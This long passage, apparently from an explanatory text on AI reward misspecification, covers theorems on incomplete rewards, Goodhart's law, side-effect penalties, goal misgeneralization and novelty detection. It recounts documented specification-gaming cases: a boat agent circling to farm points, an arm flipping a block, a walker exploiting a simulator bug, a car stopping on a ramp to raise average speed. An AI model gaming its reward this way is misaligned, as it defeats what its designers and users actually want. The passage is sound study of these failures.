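Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u must be compact, meaning that it is bounded and contains its own boundary. Roughly, going far enough in any one direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Neth's example does not meet this condition, because one can keep lowering x and raising y by the same amount forever, and the true reward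 only goes up.

If the condition holds, then for any designed reward, any attribute k that it leaves out, and any level u, however low, there is a value B such that optimization ends at or below u whenever the floor of k is below B. The reasoning extends the proof of Theorem 1. By compactness, one of the states worth at least u has the highest designed reward. If the floor allows it, the robot can start from that state, lower k a little further and raise a mentioned attribute, which gives a higher designed reward than any state worth at least u. The robot eventually exceeds that highest score too, and every state it can then be in is worth less than u.

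For example, suppose a firm divides a budget of 10 between sales, x, and its pension fund, y, so that x + y ≤ 10. The true reward is (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^(−y)), so each unit added to either one helps less than the last, and each unit taken away does more harm. The firm starts at (5, 5), which is worth 1.99, and rewards its managers for sales alone. If the pension fund cannot fall below 0, the managers end at (10, 0), worth 1.00. If they can borrow 1 from the fund, they end at (11, −1), worth −0.72. If they can borrow 5, they end at (15, −5), worth −146. The managers are rewarded the same way in all three cases, so the size of the loss depends on how far the fund can fall.

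Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler test that is sufficient for compactness. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the true reward gained per unit of resource spent on that attribute. The condition of Theorem 2 holds if each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows and eventually shrinks to 0, if U and C are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, and if raising an attribute always costs at least some fixed amount per unit. The firm passes all three parts. Its sensitivities are e^(−x) and e^(−y), and each unit costs exactly 1.

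The recommender is a milder case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as an instance of Theorem 2, but a sum of squares rises with an attribute only while that attribute is positive. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the recommender gains nothing by doing it. With this designed reward, the designer ends at 14.14 even if the floors are much lower.

### Is compactness the right condition?

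Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why optimizing a partial reward goes wrong. In his example, the true reward is the sum of two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, but the designed reward is x alone. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and together they must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The compactness condition holds, and maximizing x leads to about (4.25, 0), which has a true reward of 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), worth 4. Compactness is too weak to distinguish these cases because it guarantees a loss only when the floors are low enough, and in practice they may not be.

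Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any true reward that has a lower limit. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), whose values lie between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states as the old one did, and optimizing x from (3, 3) does the same harm as before. But every state is now worth at least 0, so the set of states worth at least 0 is unbounded and therefore not compact. A good test of whether optimization makes things worse should not depend on how the true reward is scaled when the ranking of states stays the same.

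Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance requires that every state with the highest possible true reward keeps at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum. By Theorem 1, maximizing the designed reward then cannot lead to any of these states. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned attribute starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimization then must end in a state worse than the starting one. Both conditions depend only on how the true reward ranks states, so compressing its values does not affect whether they hold.

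The recommender satisfies Minimal Balance, since its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). It fails Actual Balance from (1, 1, 7, 7), even though optimization leaves the designer worse off. If only diversity is at 0, the other three attributes can each reach 5.77, and their total of 17.3 is higher than the starting value of 16. But Neth's argument needs only a weaker condition, because by Theorem 1 optimization drives all the unmentioned attributes to their floors together. The condition is that every state with both diversity and well-being at 0 is worse than the start, and it holds here because the best such state is worth 14.14.

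On this account, the harm depends on how good the starting state was. If the recommender had started at (1, 1, 1, 1), worth 4, the same designed reward would still have ended at 14.14, a large improvement for the designer. An incomplete reward is therefore most dangerous when the things it leaves out are already in good condition, which may be why the designer left them out.

Neth's conditions, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, concern the long run and give no estimate of how soon the true reward starts to fall. When Actual Balance holds, the true reward could also fall from the first step.

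### Where a partial reward still helps

If the designer knows only that the robot will raise the designed reward, no use of the robot is guaranteed to be safe. It could raise revenue by a tiny amount ε while lowering diversity by 1/ε, so the designer's safest choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient. An efficient robot may lower diversity to gain revenue, but it never wastes resources or changes an attribute more than it needs to for the designed reward it achieves.

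Theorem 3 shows that a well-chosen partial reward helps near the starting state. The designer mentions the J attributes with the highest sensitivities at that state, and the designed reward is the true reward with every other attribute held at its current value. If U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth, any efficient change within some neighbourhood of the starting state that raises the designed reward also raises the true one.

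In the recommender example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality each have a sensitivity of 0.5, against 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The designers rewarded revenue and engagement quality because these were easier to measure, and they happened to choose the right pair. If they had rewarded diversity and well-being instead, each point gained would have meant giving up seven points of revenue or engagement quality, and the true reward would have fallen immediately.

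The theorem proves that the neighbourhood exists but does not give its size. Along the path in the table, it extends to (5, 5, 5, 5). All four sensitivities equal 0.1 there, so favouring any two attributes over the other two brings no benefit. Past that point, increasing the designed reward makes the outcome worse, even though the formula and the recommender have not changed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the designer rewrites the reward at regular intervals to mention whichever attributes are then the most sensitive, the true reward keeps rising until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal. This requires the robot to move slowly enough to stay within the safe neighbourhood between rewrites.

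A variant of this procedure reaches the best state. At each check, the designer mentions only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot holds everything else fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the designer might first mention revenue and diversity, and the robot moves to (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18. Then the designer mentions engagement quality and well-being, and the robot moves to (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20.

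Neth objects that this requires the designer to know the sensitivity of every attribute at every stage, and so to measure both the attributes and the true reward. A designer who could do that would not need a partial reward. He suggests a more modest rule: optimize until things start getting worse, stop, write a better reward and try again. The designer then needs to know only whether the true reward is rising or falling.

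Even that can be hard to know. The damage may take time to appear, and something other than the robot may have caused it. If the recommender's choices took a year to affect well-being, the designer would learn that (5, 5, 5, 5) was the place to stop only after the recommender had passed it. The rule also works only if the designer can stop the system, which Neth notes is not guaranteed.

### Holding the unmentioned attributes fixed

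Another approach is to stop the robot from changing the attributes that the reward leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2 shows that this removes the loss. Suppose the designed reward is again the true reward with the unmentioned attributes frozen at their starting values, and the robot visits only states where they have those values. The designed and true rewards are then equal in every state the robot visits, so increasing the designed reward also increases the true reward.

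How much the designer gains depends on how much of the budget is unused at the start. If the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and must keep diversity and well-being at 7, those two use 98 of the 100 units, and the total cannot rise above 16. If it starts at (1, 1, 4, 4), for a total of 10, and must keep them at 4, it can raise revenue and engagement quality to 5.83 each, for a total of 19.7. Without the restriction, the total would have ended at 14.14.

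A designer who could list the attributes to hold fixed could have put them in the reward, so researchers have looked for penalties on side effects that need no list. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want to use the same environment for something else afterwards. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, nobody can put flowers in it later.

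They represent each possible future task as a goal state that the agent might have to reach after finishing its current task. If reaching goal i from state s takes N steps, the task is worth γᴺ, and if the agent can no longer reach the goal, it is worth 0. The agent then receives an extra reward of

β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s),

where Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of future task i starting from s, and F(i) is the probability of that task, which they set equal for all possible goal states. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. The number β sets how much future tasks count, and they chose the highest value that still let the agent complete its current task.

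Suppose the designer's reward doesn't mention vases. There are ten possible goal states, each three steps away, and four of them include an intact vase. With γ = 0.9, each task is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The agent's extra reward is 0.73β if it finishes with the vase intact, but only 0.44β if it breaks the vase, because it can then complete only six of the tasks.

The extra reward differs from a simple penalty on irreversible actions, which depends only on whether the agent can return to its starting state. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Breaking the first one incurs the full penalty, so setting fire to the kitchen adds nothing to it. When the extra reward covers many future tasks, the fire reduces it far more than the broken egg does.

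An agent rewarded for preserving future options also has a reason to stop other people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a sushi dish on a conveyor belt that a person was about to eat. Eating it would remove every future task involving the sushi, so the agent went out of its way to take the dish off the belt. Their solution compares the agent with a default policy, such as doing nothing, run for the same number of steps. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would also have been possible under the default. The person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so the agent gains nothing by saving it.

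The researchers compared these rewards in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest path ran through a vase. In others, the agent had to push boxes out of the way or collect coins, which it could not undo. With no extra reward, the agent caused one to three side effects per episode, depending on the world. The reversibility reward prevented the damage to the vase but made no difference in the worlds where the task required irreversible changes. The future-task reward with a default policy avoided every side effect and left the sushi alone, wherever the researchers could compute it exactly. In the largest world, the exact calculation ran out of memory. With a neural-network approximation, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three with no extra reward.

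The future-task reward encourages the agent to keep everything reachable instead of keeping everything the same, and the designer no longer has to name each thing to protect. But what it protects still depends on design choices, including how the agent represents the world and what probability each future task is given. If the agent's description of a state does not record community well-being, a fall in well-being removes no goal states and does not lower this reward. Treating all goal states as equally likely gives no extra weight to the ones people care about most.

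The third is the default policy. Doing nothing is easy to define for a grid-world agent with a "stay put" action. For a recommender, the default might be a chronological feed, last month's ranking or an empty page, and each would make different changes count as side effects. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default open.

### Mentioning every attribute may not be enough

Proposition 2 assumes that the designed reward values the mentioned attributes correctly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a reward that rises with every attribute the designer cares about but trades them off at the wrong rates. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Theorem 6.1 shows that if the set of possible states is bounded, then for any state on the frontier, optimizing some designed reward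 that rises with every attribute ends at that state.

The worst state on the recommender's frontier has one attribute at 10 and the others at 0, for a true reward of 10, which is lower than the 14.14 that results from leaving out diversity and well-being. A designed reward that includes all four attributes, but counts a point of revenue as 1 and a point of anything else as 0.01, leads the recommender to a state with a true reward of about 10.3. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent trained to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on each. With some weightings of the two, the agent serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

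Their Theorem 5.1 covers worlds whose states form a continuous, bounded space and whose rewards are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The designer tests a designed reward on states sampled at random from some smooth distribution, and accepts it if it differs from the true reward by more than α with probability less than β. However small α and β are, some designed reward passes this test and still leads a strong enough optimizer to the worst state in the world.

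The proof constructs such a reward by copying the true reward and adding a very narrow spike at the worst state, where the reward rises to 1. Small adjustments keep the result between 0 and 1. If the spike is narrow enough, random samples almost never land on it. If it takes up a millionth of the states that the designer samples from, a thousand samples have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. An optimizer finds the spike because it looks for states with a high designed reward, and so selects the ones where that reward is too high.

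These results show that such rewards exist, but not that designers are likely to write them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the reward in their proof as not particularly natural. To estimate how likely designers are to write such a reward, we would need to know which rewards a design process tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest modelling this as a preference for simple functions, but the estimate would depend on how we measure simplicity.

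A weighted sum of a few well-understood measurements is unlikely to contain a spike of this kind by accident. The risk is greater when the measurements come from a learned perception system. In Lavaland, for example, the worst terrain got the highest score whenever the classifier labelled lava as target.

### How much a reward has to specify

A designed reward can also be judged by how much information it contains about the designer's wishes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on this information for rewards that score outcomes rather than actions. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V† that lies between two reference points. The upper one is the value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. A robot with an untrained neural network follows such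 a policy, and it probably falls over and does little harm. The lower reference point, V̄, is the value of optimizing a reward unrelated to the true one with full knowledge of the environment. A very capable agent doing this could rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants.

Their Theorem 1 states that if a fully capable agent is to achieve at least V† on average, the designed reward must contain at least

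(1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, across outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for a given outcome could achieve it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how different two probabilities are, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes the unrelated reward. The KL term grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to supply alternatives.

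The bound depends heavily on these quantities. If V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p is one in a million, the KL term is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel. A designer could supply that much. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for a coding agent by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a plan might need millions or billions of alternatives. These assumptions are illustrative, and the terabyte figure would require a random outcome to have an almost unimaginably small chance of being acceptable.

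The theorem also assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning that one outcome is bad tells the agent nothing about similar ones. Real preferences are correlated, since someone who dislikes lava in one cell will dislike it in the next. A second theorem assumes instead that outcomes fall into sets that are equally good and that the agent generalizes perfectly within each set. The same formula holds, with p now the chance of reaching some outcome in the set.

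They argue that this helps little if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Their argument is less convincing when a set is broad. Alice would accept any way of reaching the target without touching lava, and on most maps a capable robot can almost always find one. In that case p is close to 1, and the designer does not need a long list of alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting optimization can make a poor reward useful. They start from a uniform mix of the best policies that an uninformed designer could pick. They then choose a new mix that maximizes the expected designed reward times λ, the optimization pressure, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting mix. They prove that, as long as some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others, any limit on information, however small, allows a designed reward and a positive λ for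 which the new mix does better than the starting one. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

The proof uses a designed reward that adds random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. The noise is independent of what the designer wants, so it does not push the agent in any consistent direction. As with the recommender, moderate optimization favours better policies, but unlimited optimization may do great harm. Developers limit optimization by stopping training early or by penalizing departures from familiar behaviour.

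The theorem does not determine how much pressure is right for a given reward, and it does not apply to every reward. Errors in hand-written rewards are often systematic, unlike the noise in the proof. If Alice's weights all favour short routes, none penalizes lava, and the shortest route on each new map crosses lava, then even slight pressure makes the robot more likely to take that route.

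## How extrapolated rewards produce side effects and exploits

A narrow spike of reward at the worst possible state is a contrived error, but ordinary random errors affect an optimizer in much the same way if they are larger in some states than in others.

### Choosing the highest score

The designed reward in any state equals the true reward plus an error. In states like the ones Alice tested, the error is usually small, because a large one would probably have made the robot behave wrongly and she would have corrected it. In unfamiliar states, where nobody has made corrections, the error can be large in either direction. The robot looks for the highest total reward, so it avoids unfamiliar states with large negative errors but may prefer one with a large positive error to every familiar state. Even if the errors average zero over all unfamiliar states, they therefore tend to be positive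 in the ones the robot picks.

Suppose the best familiar state has a true reward of 10 and the designed reward is off by at most 0.5 in familiar states, so no familiar state scores more than 10.5. The robot can also reach twenty unfamiliar states, whose scores are unrelated to their true rewards and follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of twenty draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring unfamiliar state scores about 23.7. The robot goes there. If the true reward of unfamiliar states averages −20, Alice gets −20 on average from this choice.

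| Unfamiliar states | Standard deviation of their scores | Average score of the best one | Chance that it beats 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 29% |
| 20 | 1 | 6.9 | almost none |
| 20 | 3 | 10.6 | 49% |
| 20 | 10 | 23.7 | 99.9% |
| 200 | 10 | 32.5 | almost certain |

About 71% of the unfamiliar states score below 10.5, so a designer who checked one at random would probably find that it looked no better than the familiar options. The robot still chooses badly because the scores vary widely and it can compare many states. When it searches 200 unfamiliar states instead of 20, the average score of the state it picks rises from 23.7 to 32.5, but that state is still worth −20 on average.

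### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Researchers call this effect Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, and the example above combines two of them.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever choices are based on a noisy measure, because selecting for a high score selects partly for high true reward and partly for errors that raise the score. If true rewards and errors are independent and both follow bell curves centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a state that scores 3 has an expected true reward of only 1.5. The state with the highest score is still the best choice, even though its true reward is expected to be lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example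 of drafting basketball players on height alone, and considers this the easiest form of Goodhart to overcome, since Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount each score.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the agent into states where the old relationship between score and value no longer holds. In the example, noise explains why the winning score is as high as 23.7, but the harm comes from the unfamiliar states being worse on average than the familiar ones. No amount of data from familiar states would show this. Discounting every score by the same fraction would not help, because the robot should ignore scores from unfamiliar states altogether, and to do that it would first have to know which states are unfamiliar.

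The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward has, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower true reward. This happens because a bad state needs a much larger error than a good state to score above a high cutoff. Under a power law, states that needed larger errors to pass the cutoff tend to land further beyond it, so the highest scores tend to belong to the worse states.

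### Omitted features and features that come apart

A designed reward can fail in unfamiliar states in two ways, both of which occur in Lavaland. It can leave out a feature, which produces a side effect, or two features that it treats as interchangeable can stop being correlated, which produces an exploit.

When Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0, the robot crosses lava only because that route is shorter, and it would ignore a lava pool ten steps out of its way. The damage is a side effect that depends on what happens to lie along a good route. When the reward relies on the sensor that labels lava as target, each lava cell scores 10 points. A detour of ten dirt steps then loses 10 points and three lava cells add 30, so the robot exploits the error by seeking out lava.

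Both fit under extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two kinds. Model insufficiency occurs when a simplified formula leaves out terms that were negligible under the conditions people observed. The missing lava term fits, since it was zero on every design map. A change in regime occurs when the relationship itself differs in the new region. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate. The sensor that tracks targets correctly until it meets lava is similar.

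Features that usually occur together can also stop doing so without any new terrain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a reward for written answers that uses length as a sign of quality, because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting for a high reward then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper describes this as a causal form of Goodhart's law that would look much like the regressional form in experiments.

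### Rewards that were wrong where they were written

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies the extrapolation account to language models. Early in training, a high designed reward correlates with real quality, but optimization then moves the model toward unfamiliar outputs, where superficial features dominate the score. Several of the best-known designed rewards failed in the environments their designers had in mind, which suggests that extrapolation does not explain most failures if "unfamiliar" means a new environment.

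OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Without any change to the game, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

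*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases of this kind. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's underside, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In another, a simulated walker exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

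Someone who favours the extrapolation account can reply that circling a lagoon is unfamiliar behaviour, even in a familiar game. The designers pictured boats racing, and the score was a reasonable measure for boats that race. This reply works for the boat, the block and the speed reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, but not for cases where the reward assigns the wrong value to something ordinary.

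Suppose a lane change saves a driver commuting time worth 1 point under both rewards, but the true reward subtracts 2 points for the lane change and the designed reward subtracts only 0.5. Each lane change then gains 0.5 points under the designed reward and loses 1 point under the true reward. An agent that optimizes the designed reward changes lanes at every opportunity, and each of those lane changes is a common maneuver.

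In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine wrong rewards, training and evaluating agents in the same simulated environment for each one. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude and measured the true reward as the agents got better at earning the designed one. Four of the nine rewards scored the right things with the wrong weights, and only one of these, which penalized lane changes too lightly, lowered the true reward. Four others measured a related quantity or left out a cost, and three of these lowered the true reward. The last measured vehicle speed only near a merge, and it also lowered the true reward.

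Under the speed reward, small networks let the self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered the stopped one, but it also raised the average commute time, because the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

Omitting a cost from a reward can also produce a side effect without any new terrain. In an epidemic simulation, one designed reward counted public health and the economy but omitted the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were visible signs of infection, and did well on both public health and the economy. In the blood-glucose simulation, whether larger networks did worse depends on whose true reward one adopts. They gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerous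 lows, but Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the patient's expected costs rose. At their prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit.

| Case | What the designed reward left out or got wrong | Wrong in its design environment? | Wrong even for ordinary behaviour there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat | Finishing the race | Yes | No |
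| Lego block | Placing red on blue | Yes | No |
| Speed at the merge | Time lost by stopped cars | Yes | No |
| Lane changes | Their full cost | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Lavaland | Lava | No | No |
| Flight shopping | Red-eyes | No | No |

The last column involves some judgement, since nobody recorded exactly which behaviour each designer intended. We also can't tell from the table how common each kind is, because Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote faulty rewards, and published collections of failures draw heavily on games and simulators, where researchers train and test an agent in the same place. Such collections are unlikely to include rewards that fail only in deployment.

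The true reward could fall even when it correlated positively with the designed reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each agent, once early in training and once when the designed reward was at its peak. The correlation was lower at the peak but still high in most cases, and negative only for the speed reward. Four of the five drops in true reward were sudden, so a designer watching the trend across smaller networks would have had little warning.

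Milder errors sometimes did no harm, at least within the range of agents tested. Pan and colleagues list a misweighted reward for the Atari game Riverraid as harmless, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward first rose along with the designed reward and then fell.

There is also a general argument that side effects and exploits don't require unfamiliar states. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a designed reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that, over all possible policies, including random ones, this almost never holds. The exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or when one of them gives every policy the same return. In all other cases, because both returns are linear in the policy's occupancy measure, some change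 in how the agent spends its time raises the designed return and lowers the true one. That change can take place entirely among states the designer knows well. The theorem guarantees only that such a change exists, and a particular agent may never make it.

### Errors close to familiar behaviour

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that distance from familiar outputs is "a possible control on error" but not its universal cause. Its example is a system that produces one of five outputs.

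| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Designed reward A | Designed reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Reward A is nearly accurate for common outputs and very inaccurate for rare ones, as the extrapolation account predicts. Reward B is very inaccurate for the most common output and nearly accurate for the rest. One way to optimize either reward is to draw several outputs from the system and keep the highest-scoring one.

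With a single draw, the average true reward is 0.31. Under reward A, it rises to 0.68 with eight draws, as the system settles on output c. With more draws, rare outputs start to appear, and the true reward falls to 0.29 by a hundred draws and eventually approaches 0.10, the value of output e. Under reward B, the true reward falls immediately, to 0.18 with two draws, and approaches 0. Reward B's worst error is on the output the system already produces half the time, so the true reward falls even without rare outputs.

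Limiting how far the system can move gives mixed results for the same reason. Wahi also tested a method that could tilt the probabilities only in one direction or its opposite, and only by a limited amount. With the loosest limit, it ended with a true reward of 0.60 under reward A and 0.04 under reward B.

The distance between a system's current and starting output distributions limits how much the designed reward's average error can grow. If the error varies over a range of at most M, the average can grow by no more than M√(d/2), where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting distribution. With M = 1 and d = 0.02, the limit is 0.1. This bound applies only to growth, so the error at the start may already be large. A larger distance does not necessarily mean a larger error, because the system may have moved away from outputs that the reward overrates.

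The five outputs are an invented example, and Wahi reports no new experiments on language models. The example can refute the idea that distance always causes the error, but it can't show whether real designed rewards look more like A or B.

### Errors that the learner never reaches

The robot at the start of this section compared every state it could reach, but many learning algorithms don't. Policy gradient, the main way to train language models with reinforcement learning, samples outputs from the current model and makes the better ones more likely. An output that the model almost never produces has almost no influence on training, however high its score.

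Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. A wrong reward is usually benign if it lies below the model's current average reward, because outputs that score below average generally don't become more likely. It is also benign if the output is improbable enough at the start of training. However, the highest starting probability the proof allows shrinks exponentially with training time, by a factor of about 22,000 per unit of time if the feature vectors have length 1. The result therefore offers little assurance when training runs for a long time.

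A wrong reward can even help. In the simplest version of their model, the number that determines an output's probability grows at a rate equal to

probability × (reward − average reward).

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and everything else scores −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The mediocre output's logit grows at 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.16 and the best output's at 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018, about 90 times slower. The model settles on the mediocre output, the average reward rises to nearly 0.8, and learning becomes very slow. If the designed reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the model learns to produce the best output instead. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough to begin with.

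The same mechanism also produces a harmful error that is not an exploit. If the reward gives a middling score to a common but bad output, the model can get stuck producing it, even though the reward never ranks it above the best output.

These proofs assume a single input, a simple form of model and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also ran experiments on four language models and 13 learned reward models, comparing the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy with a version that ignores errors that are harmless under their theory. This version usually predicted the results of training better. But its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so the harm a reward will do remains hard to predict from a list of its errors.

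### A correct reward and the wrong policy

An agent can also go wrong in new situations when its reward is correct in every situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

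This failure resembles the one involving the two sensors in Lavaland. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "go right" agreed on every training level, so training could not distinguish them. In Lavaland, Alice chose between the sensors and wrote her choice into the reward, whereas CoinRun's reward was unambiguous and the learning algorithm determined which goal the policy pursued.

Langosco and colleagues tell the two apart by checking how the agent scores on the reward it was given. The robot that crosses lava scores highly because its reward is wrong, while the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores nothing because it is no longer pursuing its reward. Doubting the reward could therefore protect the robot but not the CoinRun agent.

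Success rates can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it in 55.50% of them. The paper suggests that the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training levels helped, though the amount of variety needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agents by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. They gradually enlarged the region around that corner where the cheese could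 appear, and the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

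## Detecting unfamiliar states before acting on the reward

Alice's robot in the lava and the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin failed for different reasons. But both had reached states unlike the ones that shaped their behaviour, and both carried on as usual. A novelty detector is a separate program that compares each new state with a record of familiar ones and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Building one requires no knowledge of the true reward.

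Suppose Alice wants a detector of unfamiliar states for her robot. She drives the robot over her test maps and saves its sensor readings. She then chooses a representation, the list of numbers that will stand for each state. In the version of Lavaland with a terrain classifier, a detector that works from the classifier's labels gives the same score to real grass and to lava mislabeled as grass, while one that works from the raw readings can separate them. Alice fits a novelty score to most of the saved states and holds back the rest, because scores tend to be lower on the states used for fitting than on other familiar states. She then sets a threshold that few of the held-back states exceed.

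In deployment, the robot scores each state along its planned route before setting off. If no score exceeds the threshold, it goes. Otherwise it can try another route, hand over to a cautious backup policy, or stop and ask Alice. The robot can score the whole route in advance only if it knows what the route contains. If it sees just the next cell, it has to run the check before each step.

Trying another route after an alarm brings back the problem of choosing the highest score. Suppose the detector has an independent 5% chance of missing each lava route, and the planner tries the next shortest route after each alarm. If the twenty shortest routes all cross lava, there is a 64% chance that the detector misses one and the robot takes it. If the robot instead asks Alice after the first alarm, the risk is only 5%.

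### Four novelty scores

Suppose the robot has two terrain sensors that each report one number. On the design maps, each sensor's readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the two sensors always agree. In deployment, the sensors read (2, 2), (2, −2) and (20, 20).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state lies from the average familiar state, rescaled by how much familiar states vary in each direction:

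M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ is the average familiar state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Because the sensors always agree, every entry of Σ is 1 and the matrix has no inverse. The usual repair is to add a small number to each diagonal entry. With 0.1 added, the formula becomes

M² = (x₁ + x₂)²/4.2 + (x₁ − x₂)²/0.2,

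so a disagreement between the sensors counts 21 times as heavily as an equally large change in their sum. The readings (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.95 and 8.9.

This distance treats the familiar states as a single cluster. μ and Σ would be the same if half the cells were dirt, all with readings of (−1, −1), and half were grass, all with readings of (1, 1). A cell with a reading of (0, 0) would then resemble neither terrain, yet its distance would be 0, the lowest possible.

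Ensemble disagreement uses several models trained to predict the same thing from different random starts or different samples of the data. The score is the spread of their predictions,

u(x) = √((1/K) Σₖ (fₖ(x) − f̄(x))²),

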